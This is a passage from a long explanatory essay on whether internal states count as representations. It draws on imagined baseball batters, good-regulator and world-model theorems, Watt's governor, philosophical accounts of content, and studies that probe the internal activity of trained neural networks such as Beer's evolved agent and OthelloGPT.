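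Ned's choices also don't reveal exactly how likely he thinks a change-up is. If the pitcher threw a change-up after 90 per cent of fastballs instead of 60, Ned would make the same choices with a different estimate. Nayebi proves that simple bets can leave predictions undetermined in this way, and that more varied bets can recover them. We could ask Ned to choose between betting on a change-up and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If he prefers the change-up to a lottery that wins half the time, but not to one that wins 70 per cent of the time, his estimate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

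Another way to tell the batters apart is to give them a new task. Suppose their coach now tells them to swing only at fastballs and let change-ups go by. If Lee's switch simply delays his swing after a fastball, he will be ready to swing late when he should be ready not to swing at all. Ned can use his estimate for the new task without practice. The devaluation experiments with rats relied on the same reasoning.

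Errors from swing to swing can help too, as they would in testing Gray's two-state model. Moore's machines work in steps, so two of them can be equivalent even if one does far more work at each step. With people, we can also measure how long that work takes. If Max searched his whole list before each pitch, he would get slower as the game went on. If Ned compared odds, he might be slower when they were close to even.

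Behavioural evidence can rule out many mechanisms, but it can't reduce them to one. Someone could build a version of Lee that had extra switches for new tasks and the same delays as Ned. This version would match the data, so we could reject it only because it was needlessly complicated or because no nervous system could work that way.

Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. If we moved Lee's switch from right to left between pitches, he should behave as if the last pitch had been a fastball even though it was a change-up. Changing the last entry on Max's list should have the same effect, while changing earlier entries should have none. Such an intervention can show which part of a batter carries the effect of the past, but whether that part stands for the pitch is a further question.

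### Theorems about regulators

Several theorems appear to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them, though "model" doesn't mean the same thing in every theorem. If good control does require a model, ecological psychologists would be wrong whatever experiments on batters and fielders showed.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that keeps some outcome as steady as possible while a system around it changes. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they assumed that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. An example would be a heating controller that always correctly detects whether the weather is cold, mild or hot. If two settings keep the room equally comfortable on cold days, alternating between them works as well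 as always using one, but is needlessly complicated. The simplest successful controller has one setting for each kind of weather, so its settings correspond systematically to the weather. In Conant and Ashby's sense, this makes it a model of the weather.

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved less than their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem doesn't cover regulators that are more complicated than necessary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that even a regulator that always does the same thing would count as a model. For example, if a cellar stays at its target of 12 degrees all year, the best controller always leaves the heater off, and the theorem would still count it as modelling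 the weather.

Conant and Ashby inferred from their theorem that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Ecological psychologists can accept both claims, since they never denied that brains have consistent ways of responding to each situation, and a model in Conant and Ashby's sense need be nothing more. A fielder who makes one particular adjustment for each optical acceleration is such a model, though he predicts nothing. The theorem also has little bearing on a batter awaiting a pitch, who can't see what the pitcher has decided.

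In 1976, Francis and Wonham published a more demanding result from control engineering, the *internal model principle*. It applies to linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. If a controller cancels a disturbance completely, even when the system's properties change slightly, it must contain a part that could itself generate disturbances of that kind.

Cruise control illustrates the principle. Suppose a long hill slows a car by 1 m/s every second. If the controller adds 0.5 m/s² of acceleration for each 1 m/s of lost speed, the car will settle at 2 m/s below the set speed, because only an error of that size produces enough push to balance the hill. To remove the error, the controller needs a stored push that grows while the car is too slow and stays constant once the car reaches the set speed. The stored push then follows the same rule as the hill's pull, since both stay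 constant. To cancel a disturbance that rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency.

Here the "model" is a part of the controller that changes in the same way as the disturbance. Ecological psychologists could accept this, since Stepp and Turvey's oscillator shared the driver's average rhythm and neural resonance theory depends on matching rhythms. They would say the stored push balances the hill without describing it. But when the road levels out, the push is still set for the hill, and the car goes too fast until the controller corrects it. A cognitive psychologist could reasonably say that the controller is briefly wrong about the road. Either way, the principle concerns disturbances that follow a known rule, so it does not cover the next pitch, which follows no such rule.

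Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it acts and receives new input. They define a good regulator as one that can stay within a set of acceptable conditions forever if it starts in the right circumstances. This includes organisms that regulate themselves and agents that see only part of their surroundings. They assume that time passes in steps and nothing happens at random.

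Suppose a pitcher strictly alternates fastballs and change-ups, and a batter alternates his preparation in the same way. If they start in step, the batter will always be ready for the right pitch, so an observer can say that when he is ready for a fastball, he believes one is coming. Both switch after each pitch, so the belief changes as it should. The observer would see the same thing whether the batter was watching the pitches closely or just alternating with his eyes shut.

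For Virgo and colleagues, a system has a model if a consistent interpretation of it is available. The observer decides what counts as the agent and what its goal is, and the same system usually allows many interpretations. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense, though they call it trivial because a doorstop has only one state and the belief we attribute to it can never change. A detective's model is not trivial, because her beliefs change with each clue. They insist that the patterns that make such interpretations possible are real, but they also write that "models and dynamical coupling appear to be two sides of the same coin".

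Ecological psychologists should find this theorem easy to accept. It allows us to describe a coupled system as having beliefs, but not to explain its behaviour by them, because we derive that interpretation from the behaviour itself. A cognitive psychologist who claims that the batter's expectation causes his swing needs more than this theorem to support the claim.

### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues directed their theorem at the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations because the world is its own best model. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the odds that an action will lead to a given result never change. Its goals can involve many steps, and its success rate on each goal must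 be at least a certain fraction of the best possible agent's.

The theorem shows that we can approximately reconstruct the odds from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a sticking door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and the agent must press one of two buttons before the next ten pushes. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most six times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than six times. Red has a 35 per cent chance of success, so a competent agent presses blue. If we raise the limit from six to seven, red's chance rises to 62 per cent and the agent should switch to red. We can infer from where it switches that the door opens about seven times in ten.

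If *p* is the true probability of a result, *n* the maximum number of steps in a goal, and δ the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible performance, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with δ at 0.1, the limit is about 0.22 when goals have up to 11 steps and 0.07 when they have up to 101. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula's guarantee did not apply to them, but the reconstruction was still fairly accurate on average. It improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

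*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully see their surroundings. In this setting, an agent that sees nothing useful can still pursue the test goals as well as possible by making one informed choice at the start and then wandering at random, so only the first choice shows what it knows. Cifuentes adds that an agent may need no knowledge of its surroundings if its goals concern what it observes instead of what really happens.

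The "model" in these theorems is the information we can recover about the odds from what the agent would do in every situation. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that this information exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass the test without any planning.

Ecological psychologists can accept the mathematics and reply that skilled performers are not general agents. Richens and colleagues themselves prove that if an agent only has to be good at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, we can learn nothing about the odds from its choices. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is competent at only some goals, different models of its surroundings can fit its behaviour equally well. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026)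 also describes the goals in the proof as feeling unnatural. For a fielder, they would be like choosing between bets on how many of the next hundred balls he will catch, when his task is to catch the current one.

Ecological psychologists could point out that surroundings often show what is likely to happen in them. A hiker can see that a wet log is slippery and choose another way across a stream. We might use her choices to work out the odds of slipping, but she needed only to look at the log. They would say that she perceived the log's affordances, the actions it allows.

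This reply doesn't work for things out of sight. Suppose two agents stand in the same corridor and must choose between the red and blue buttons before they can see the door. One has learned about a door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, the other about a door that opens on 30 per cent. If both are competent, they will press different buttons in the same surroundings, so the difference must be in them. An ecological psychologist can call this difference attunement, but each agent is attuned to the behaviour of a door it cannot yet see.

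## When an internal state counts as a representation

The two agents in the corridor and the batter who heard the coach's tip all have internal states shaped by their past. So does the bent spring, but nobody thinks its state represents anything. Philosophers have proposed several tests for which internal states are representations, and a state can pass one and fail another.

### More than a reliable connection

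Most theorists think an internal state must do more than reliably vary with something to represent it, as mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. The philosopher William Bechtel explains in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that this is because a representation must be able to be wrong, which mere covariation doesn't allow. Theorists usually add that the state must have the function of carrying this information, which means that some other process uses the state and that the state exists because it was useful in that way. The state then misrepresents if it occurs without the condition it is supposed to indicate.

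If a theory defines representation partly by function, a state may not have to be reliable at all to count as a representation. Following Ruth Millikan, Bechtel imagines an instrument for detecting radiation leaks that has only ever given false alarms, because there has never been a leak. The alarm has never varied with radiation, but it still represents a leak each time it sounds.

The philosopher William Ramsey set a stricter test in 2007. *Ecological Representations* (Golonka and Wilson, 2019) reports his view that an inner state with effects counts as a representation only if it does a job that we can't explain without saying that it represents something. The current in a doorbell fails this test. It reliably indicates that someone is pressing the button, but we can explain the chime completely by saying that the current causes it. A walker's map passes, because we can't explain how she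 uses it to choose a route without mentioning the places it shows.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski think an internal state counts as a representation because of its *structural similarity* to what it represents. The distances between villages on a good map are proportional to the real distances, and a walker reaches her destination because of that match. If we stretched one side of the map, she would go wrong in a corresponding way. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) treats the question as one about mechanisms and sketches how a mechanism must work for an explanation that mentions representations to be genuine.

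Nicholas Shea's account is more permissive. He requires an *exploitable relation* between the state and the world, which can be a structural match or just a correlation. The relation must help explain how the system achieves its *task functions*, which are results that it produces in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or something similar has reinforced.

Andy Clark and Rick Grush emphasise decoupling. Signals from a moving arm take time to reach the brain, so the brain might run an inner model of the arm to estimate those signals before they arrive. It could also run the model when the arm is still, to try out a movement before making it.

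Mark Bickhard argues that an internal state counts as a representation only if the system itself can detect when the state is wrong. A radiation alarm fails this test because it takes an engineer to discover that the alarm was false. Golonka and Wilson illustrate his concern with a child who has a page of words and no teacher. Nothing on the page shows her when she has misread a word, so she cannot learn from her mistakes.

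### The governor on a steam engine

Philosophers have debated these requirements using the example of a device James Watt built to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. Two arms, each with a metal ball on the end, are hinged to an upright spindle that turns with the flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

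At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical satisfies

cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. If the arms are 30 centimetres long, an angle of 45 degrees goes with about 65 turns a minute and an angle of 60 degrees with about 77. It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed.

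Timothy van Gelder argued in 1995 that a system can control its behaviour without representations. His example was Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the valve, adjust it and repeat. The computer would need representations, but the governor does the same job without them, and van Gelder thought that minds might work more like the governor.

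Van Gelder observes that ordinary explanations of Watt's centrifugal governor never mention representations, and holds that we should call something a representation only if doing so helps to explain the system. Bechtel answers that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added spinning arms whose angle changes with the speed and can move the valve. Someone who didn't understand the machine would first have to learn how the angle of the arms registers the speed.

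Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between arm angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation, and Bechtel agrees. Van Gelder added that the two don't properly correlate anyway, because the arms lag behind. If the engine's load suddenly drops and the spindle goes from 65 turns a minute to 77, the arms still hang near 45 degrees for a moment. Van Gelder concluded that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. Bechtel holds that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, which is no surprise, since effects often lag behind their causes.

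Van Gelder's deepest reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. He thought representation was "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for such a close relationship. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it also helps to change.

Bechtel's replies show that delay and coupling do not rule out representation, but his positive case is less convincing. A bicycle has a chain because the pedals can't turn the back wheel directly, and the chain moves faster when the pedals do, but nobody says that the chain represents the pedals. He could reply that the chain drives the wheel itself, whereas the governor's arms only adjust a valve that controls a much greater force, but the handle of a tap does that too, and nobody calls it a representation.

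The two philosophers agree on how the governor works and that a representation stands in for something, which enables a system to behave appropriately. They disagree about whether being a reliable link in a causal chain is enough to stand in for something, and no further discovery about the governor could settle that. The arms pass Shea's test if Watt's design gives them a task function. They also have a weak structural similarity to the engine's speed, because larger arm angles go with higher speeds. But they fail Ramsey's test if causes alone explain the valve's movement. They also fail the tests of decoupling and detectable error. If the spindle came loose, the arms would drop, the valve would open and the engine would race, but nothing in the governor could detect the error.

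The governor may be too simple an example. *embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that critics of representation rely too much on intuitions about systems like the governor, and suggests comparing cognition instead with the MONIAC, a computer that modelled a national economy by the flow of water between tanks. Like the governor, it changed smoothly, but its water levels stood for sums of money, and economists could use it to study the effects of a tax cut. So smooth physical change is compatible with representation. However, the economists decided what the water levels stood for, and nobody decides what the states of a batter's brain stand for.

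Even if Bechtel is right about the governor, it does not follow that a batter thinks a fastball is coming. Bechtel calls the governor's arms a very low-level representation, and he credits van Gelder's side with making us ask whether a given behaviour needs anything more.

### Four batters

Suppose Lee and Ned again face the pitcher who throws a change-up after 60 per cent of his fastballs and never throws two change-ups in a row. Lee has a switch for the last pitch, and Ned has a table of odds. Two new batters join them. Ray keeps a running average of recent pitch speeds, and Sid runs an inner simulation of the pitcher.

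If Lee acquired his switch because it helped him hit, it passes Shea's test. Its position varies with the last pitch and, less reliably, with the next one. The link with the next pitch explains more directly why his preparation succeeds, so the switch more plausibly represents the next pitch. After a fastball, it would then represent a coming change-up, and it would be wrong whenever another fastball came. Ramsey could object that a fastball moves the switch, the switch delays the swing, and nothing is left to explain. The switch also moves the same way whether or not Lee was ready for the pitch, so he cannot detect a mistake.

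Ray's average moves halfway towards the speed of each new pitch. If it is 80 miles per hour, an 85-mile-per-hour fastball raises it to 82.5, and a change-up at 75 then lowers it to 78.75. If he prepares for whichever pitch is closer to his average, he will always prepare for a repeat of the last pitch. Against this pitcher, he will be right only when one fastball follows another, which happens 25 per cent of the time (0.625 × 0.4).

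Whether Ray's average is wrong depends on what it represents. It is an accurate summary of recent speeds but a very poor estimate of the next one. On Shea's account, Ray's history can determine which of these it represents. If Ray learned to use the average against pitchers who repeated themselves, it was useful because it matched the speed of the next pitch, so against this pitcher it misrepresents that speed.

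Ray's average also shows why detectable error is hard to test from outside. We can write his rule in two ways:

new average = old average + ½ × (latest speed − old average)

new average = ½ × old average + ½ × latest speed

The two versions always give the same result, but only the first calculates how far the old average was from the latest speed. Ray's brain contains a signal of that error if it works in the first way but not the second, though his swings would be the same in either case.

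Ned's table is structurally similar to the pitcher's habits, since its numbers are proportional to how often the pitcher throws each pitch, and Ned can use it for unfamiliar bets and tasks. A second fastball in a row does not show that his 60 per cent for a change-up is wrong. But if change-ups follow only 40 of the next 100 fastballs, the result is about four standard deviations below the 60 that the table predicts, since the standard deviation is about 5. Ned can detect the error if he compares the table with what happens. If he just adds each pitch to his counts, the table will gradually improve without his ever registering that it was wrong.

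Sid can run his simulation several pitches ahead. After a fastball, there is a 60 per cent chance of a change-up followed by a fastball, and a 16 per cent chance of two more fastballs, so the pitch after next has a 76 per cent chance of being a fastball. Ned could get the same answer by going through his table twice, but then he would be using it as a simulation. So the difference between them depends less on what they have stored than on how they use it. Even an accurate simulation would not guide Sid's action if it had no effect on his swing.

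All four states continue to affect the batters when no pitch is in view. The oscillator also kept running ahead briefly after Stepp and Turvey cut its connection. Decoupling is too weak a test if it only requires a state to last for a while without contact. The table therefore uses the stricter version, in which the batter can use the state in place of the thing itself to work out what would happen.

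| Test | Lee's switch | Ray's average | Ned's table | Sid's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job only a representation does | Fails | Fails | Passes if he uses it for new tasks | Passes |
| Structural similarity that guides action | Trivial at best | Weak | Passes | Passes |
| Exploitable relation and task function | Passes if he learned it | Passes if he learned it | Passes | Passes |
| Use in place of the thing itself | Fails | Fails | Passes if he chains the odds | Passes |
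| Error the batter can detect | Fails | Depends on how he updates it | Passes if he checks the odds | Passes if he checks his predictions |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Ray's average is higher when recent pitches were faster, so it has some structure in common with them, but the mercury in a thermometer has the same kind of structure in common with temperature. If that is enough to pass the test of structural similarity, the test doesn't exclude the simple indicators it was supposed to exclude.

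Real batters seem to do more than Lee or Ray could. The experts in Gray's simulation used information about a pitcher's tendencies as soon as they were told it. Being told could plausibly change a table of odds or an internal simulation, but it is hard to see how it could change a record of the last pitch or an average of past speeds.

### Whether a function can make a state true or false

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would reject most of the passes in Shea's row. *Ecological psychology is radical enough* (Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja, 2019) reports that Hutto and Myin think a state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate, about something else. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings are not true or false about its age. If the tree fails to add a ring in a drought, a person who counts the rings to find its age will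 get it wrong, but the rings themselves will not be inaccurate. Hutto and Myin use the term "Hard Problem of Content" for the lack of any scientific explanation of how content arises.

Millikan and Bechtel could reply that nothing uses the rings, whereas the batter uses the switch. But a function by itself explains only how something can fail. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function without representing anything falsely. Defenders of function can answer that Lee's preparation succeeds only if a particular kind of pitch arrives, so the switch's success depends on the world in a way that the heart's does not. But a key also works only if the lock has a certain shape, and fitting the lock does not make the key true. Defenders of function still need to show why the condition for Lee's success is also a condition for truth. Shea answers that attributing content is justified when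 it explains patterns of success and failure. This is a reason to attribute content to Lee's switch, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that causes and functions already explain those patterns.

Hutto and Myin's claim is about the most basic forms of cognition. They can accept that a batter who tells himself "change-up next" has said something true or false, but they deny that he needs content that can be true or false to get ready without words.

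### Information without content

Myin makes a similar complaint about ecological psychology. Gibson's followers say that patterns in light "specify" the surroundings and are "about" affordances. Myin argues that this only moves content from the head into the world, where it is just as hard to explain.

Segundo-Ortin and colleagues reply that specification is a lawful relation between surroundings, information and perception, and involves no content. They say that information is meaningful because it allows an organism to act, and that this has nothing to do with truth. They also deny that information exists independently of organisms. Gibson's example of a person in a lit room full of dense fog shows what they mean by information. Light still reaches her eyes, but it has no structure that corresponds to the walls and furniture, so she can't see them.

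Other critics want to drop specification altogether. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that patterns in light become information only when someone uses them. Myin suggests that an organism's history of successful interactions makes it sensitive to certain patterns, so the patterns need not describe anything.

If information has no content, ecological psychologists need another explanation of perceptual mistakes. They can say that the person relied on a pattern that did not specify what mattered, as a beginner does when judging a ball's arrival time by how fast its image grows. This explains mistakes about a ball in flight well, but it does not apply to a batter awaiting a change-up that never comes, because no pattern available to him specified the pitch. Myin's appeal to history handles this case better because it allows past pitches to affect the batter, but Myin still has to explain how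 one remark from a coach can replace a history of interactions.

### Ecological representations

Sabrina Golonka came to a different conclusion after reading Bechtel on the governor. In a 2015 blog post, *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*, she argued that ecological information meets Bechtel's criteria for a representation. Bechtel had quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, for whom X *designates* Y if a process that takes X as input behaves in a way that depends on Y. Patterns in light are distinct from the objects that produce them, but animals use the patterns to act appropriately towards the objects. Golonka concluded that these patterns could be representations outside the animal.

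A reader replied with the example of an intercom. Speech makes the voltage in the wire vary, and the varying voltage reproduces the speech at the other end. By the same definition, the voltage inside the intercom represents the voice, so the signals that travel from the ear to the brain should be representations inside the listener. Golonka accepted the analysis of the intercom but was not sure whether to call the brain's activity a representation.

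By 2019, Golonka and Wilson thought this could be reasonable. They distinguish controlling an action from selecting one. Controlling an action requires information that changes from moment to moment with the surroundings. They cite a study in which experienced drivers could not realistically mime steering a car, and often made movements that would have been disastrous on the road. Selecting an action requires much less. A sign on a door that reads "Danger: Bear Inside" can make people stay away, although no light from the bear reaches them. Golonka and Wilson suggest that the sign reactivates brain activity that the sound of the word "bear" has caused in the past. This activity can lead someone to run away, but it can't guide her legs as she runs.

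Their proposal handles the coach's tip better than the ecological accounts that avoid representations do. After two fastballs, the batter could remember the words "change-up next" and so choose to swing later. The flight of the ball would then guide the swing itself. This would count as decoupling, and it leaves prospective control unchanged.

Golonka and Wilson claim that their representations have an advantage over those of cognitive psychology. Laws connect information with the world, they argue, so its content is not arbitrary and an animal can detect a mismatch. But the coach's words have no such lawful connection with the next pitch, so the advantage seems to disappear when the batter needs an expectancy. They could reply that the words acquired their effect through use alongside real change-ups, and that the batter will find out he was wrong if a fastball arrives. That is reasonable,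 but a cognitive psychologist could say the same about a stored estimate. Golonka and Wilson add that their theory does not depend on the word "representation".

Van Dijk and Myin (2019), in *Ecological neuroscience*, object to any account that explains an organism's behaviour by a representation inside it. They argue that if what an organism does determines what its brain activity represents, we can't say that the representation caused what it did. For example, if Lee's switch represents a change-up only because it makes him prepare for one, we can't explain his preparation by saying that he represents a change-up.

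The objection works against that way of assigning content, but Shea and Millikan can avoid the circle. For them, Lee's past successes determine what the switch represents, and the switch then helps to explain what he does today. Van Dijk and Myin could still say that the switch's physical effects explain today's swing without reference to its history. That is true of a single swing, but the history matters when we ask why Lee has a switch that suits this pitcher.

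### Content as a way of explaining

Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs, in the only sense that he thought mattered, if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the *intentional stance* towards it. This means treating the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would be rational for something that had them. He thought that we should stop looking for a special ingredient that makes a state a representation. Virgo and colleagues interpret regulators as having beliefs in a similar way.

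One objection is that the stance is too easy to take. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes even Watt's governor in terms of *active inference*, a theory that explains perception and action by the predictions of an inner model. Dennett could answer that this redescription adds nothing to the mechanical explanation of the governor, whereas attributing beliefs to people allows predictions we could not otherwise make. The stance also distinguishes Lee from Ned. "He expects a change-up" correctly predicts how both of them prepare after a fastball. But if their coach tells them to let change-ups go by, the same description may fail to predict what Lee does, because his switch only delays his swing. So we have more reason to say that Ned expects the pitch.

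Frances Egan separates what a mechanism calculates from what we say the calculation is about. Ray's mechanism calculates a weighted average of its inputs, and would calculate the same function in a heater that tracked the temperature of bathwater. For Egan, "expected speed of the next pitch" is a gloss we add to show how the calculation helps Ray to bat. How useful the gloss is depends on what we want to explain.

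Many cognitive psychologists would find this unsatisfying, because they want a batter's expectation to be one of the causes of his swing, not a gloss on it. Egan can reply that the physical state that carries out the calculation causes the swing, so the causal explanation is complete. Her reply keeps the psychologists' mechanisms and mathematics, and it allows an ecological psychologist to accept both while using a different gloss, such as a batter's attunement to a pitcher.

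## Reading the internal structure of trained networks

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. Training changes these strengths until the network does its task well. Researchers can then record the activity of every unit, copy the network, alter any part of it and run it again on the same input. Nobody can record everything that happens in a batter's nervous system between two pitches, or reset one part of it and have him face the same pitch again. Internal states are therefore much easier to find in a network, but it is still hard to say whether they represent anything, even when the network has only 14 units.

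### An agent that catches circles

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent with a network of that size. The agent slides from side to side while objects fall towards it, and it must end up under circles and away from diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed seven sensory neurons, which connect to five interneurons and two motor neurons. Beer set the connection strengths with an evolutionary algorithm, which scored networks on 24 falling objects and kept and varied the better ones. The best agent earned 97.08 per cent of the maximum score over 10,000 random trials.

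This agent first centres the object in its view and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. The sweeps shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but if it is a diamond, the agent pauses during a sweep and then moves away. Beer tried other shapes and found that the agent responds mainly to width. It switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units, which is between the circle's 30 and the diamond's 42.4.

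To test when the agent decides whether to catch an object, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond partway through its fall. If the agent had already decided, it should have caught the diamond as if it were still a circle. Whether it did depended on when the swap happened, and the outcome alternated between catching and not catching for successive swap times until late in the fall. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent has decided before its movement expresses the decision.

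Beer explained the agent's behaviour by working out what it would do if an object stayed still. For each position of the object, the network would settle into a state that moved the agent towards or away from it at a certain speed. But a falling object moves on before the network has settled, so the agent is always behind and overshoots the middle. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia". A wide object produces a larger region in which the agent tends to move away, and the overshoot carries the agent into that region. When Beer reduced the lag by making the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

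The agent wrongly caught some shapes that were almost diamonds because their width left it in a region where it stopped moving. From his explanation, Beer made the surprising prediction that the agent would also wrongly catch objects in two ranges of width greater than any it had met. He found both ranges, one between widths of about 48 and 54 and the other starting at about 59. He had therefore predicted new behaviour, rather than only redescribing the old, without referring to representations.

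Beer found no circle detector in the network, and no combination of interneurons whose activity stood for the object's width. He accepted that the agent needs internal states, since the same view of an object can lead to a catch or an avoidance depending on the network's earlier activity. But he thought these states matter because they shape the agent's movement and its response to what it senses next, as part of a single system that includes the agent's body and the falling object. Physical systems in general have internal states, so he did not think an internal state was automatically a representation.

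Beer acknowledged that the task suits this conclusion because the object never leaves the agent's view. The philosopher Andy Clark, who had described some problems as representation-hungry, praised the analysis as a tour de force in his commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. He observed that Beer was also trying to begin explaining behaviour that seems to call for more traditional explanations.

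A controller can do a similar task without even an internal lag. Later researchers evolved one with no internal state to stop above the wider of two humps. It responded only to its current speed and one distance reading. That reading changed faster over the narrow hump, so the same fixed rule led to a different speed by the time the controller reached the top, and its movement thus carried the effect of what it had just passed over.

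### Measuring what a network carries

Other researchers have used information theory to find out what such agents keep track of. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define representation as the information that an agent's internal states carry about its surroundings beyond what its sensors carry at that moment. They write this as

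*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*)

where *E* is the state of the surroundings, *M* is the internal state and *S* is the state of the sensors. The formula measures what *M* tells us about *E* if we already know *S*.

Suppose a falling block is equally likely to be drifting left or right, and the sensors show the same pattern either way. If the agent's internal state always matches the direction, *R* is 1 bit. If it matches nine times out of ten, *R* is about 0.53 bits. If someone paints an arrow on the block to show its direction, and the sensors can read the arrow, *R* drops to zero, although nothing inside the agent has changed.

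Marstaller and his colleagues evolved agents for a harder version of Beer's task. Blocks two or four units wide fell diagonally, and the agent had to catch the narrow ones and avoid the wide ones. It had four sensors with a gap in the middle, and only three of the eight patterns they could produce identified a block unambiguously, so the agent had to combine what it sensed at different moments. As the agents got better at the task over many generations, *R* increased.

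This is good evidence that evolution favours internal states that make up for what the sensors miss. But a positive *R* is a lower standard for representation than most philosophers use. A spring that stays bent after a weight is removed carries information about that weight, so it would have a positive *R* too.

Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, found a similar problem with treating information about the future as a sign of prediction. They evolved 100 networks that received no input and drove their surroundings with a rhythm they produced. They then played these rhythms to 100 random networks that had no effect on their surroundings. The activity of both groups carried similar amounts of information about what the surroundings would do next, even though only the first group produced the rhythms.

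Their next task required memory. A network received a signal for 5 units of time, nothing for the next 10, and then a second signal one step stronger or weaker than the first. It had to indicate which. Because the second signal was always close to the first, any trace of the first also carried information about the second. Random networks that could not do the task carried about as much predictive information in total as networks that had evolved to do it. But the random networks tended to lose this information during the wait, while the evolved ones kept it.

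The experimenters then allowed nine possible second signals for each first signal instead of two. The first signal was now a poorer guide to the second, so the networks carried much less information about the second, but they still did the task without further training. They had been storing the first signal all along, and their information about the second came from a regularity in the task. Both sides of the dispute can use this result, because it supports ecological psychologists' suspicion that the "predictions" researchers find sometimes only reflect the surroundings, but also shows that a network needs a lasting internal state when the surroundings do not supply the information the task requires.

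The agent's body can also help bridge such a gap. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes agents that must catch a second falling object only if it is smaller than the first. Some evolved strategies that hardly involved the body, while others relied on it heavily. For example, an agent could stop in a different place after a large object than after a small one, so that its position would record the first object's size.

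### Reading a network with a probe

Large networks have too many units for anyone to analyse them as Beer analysed his agent, so researchers often use probes. A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight and adds up the results. A high total might indicate a fastball and a low total a change-up.

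A powerful probe can mislead because it might calculate the correct answer itself, from raw traces of the input that the network never combined. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the *control task* in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe to give arbitrary labels to the same inputs. Suppose a probe reads the real variable with 97 per cent accuracy. If the same kind of probe also learns the arbitrary labels with 95 per cent accuracy, the first result is weak evidence about the network. If it manages only 55 per cent on the arbitrary labels, the network has probably made the real variable easy to read.

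Second, the information a probe finds may have no effect on the network's behaviour. Max, the invented batter, keeps a list of every pitch but consults only the last entry, so the rest of the list never influences his swing. A probe could read the whole list, and a control task would not reveal that most of it is unused, because the entries are real.

Researchers have to change a state to find out whether a network uses it. In an *intervention*, they alter the activity that the probe reads and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. If changing the state that supposedly records a fastball does not affect what the network predicts next, either the network was not using that state or it was also getting the information from somewhere else.

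### A network that learned Othello

One of the best-known uses of both methods involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on written lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

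The network, OthelloGPT, is a small network related to those behind chatbots. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), it has eight layers, and 512 numbers describe its activity at each point. Its vocabulary is 60 moves, one for each square that starts empty. The most studied version learned from games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are allowed but nothing about how to win.

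A list of moves does not show the board, so finding the legal moves requires working out which discs have turned over, perhaps several times. Li and colleagues found that they could read the state of the board from the network's activity, but only with a nonlinear probe. When they used this finding to change the activity, the network's predicted moves changed too.

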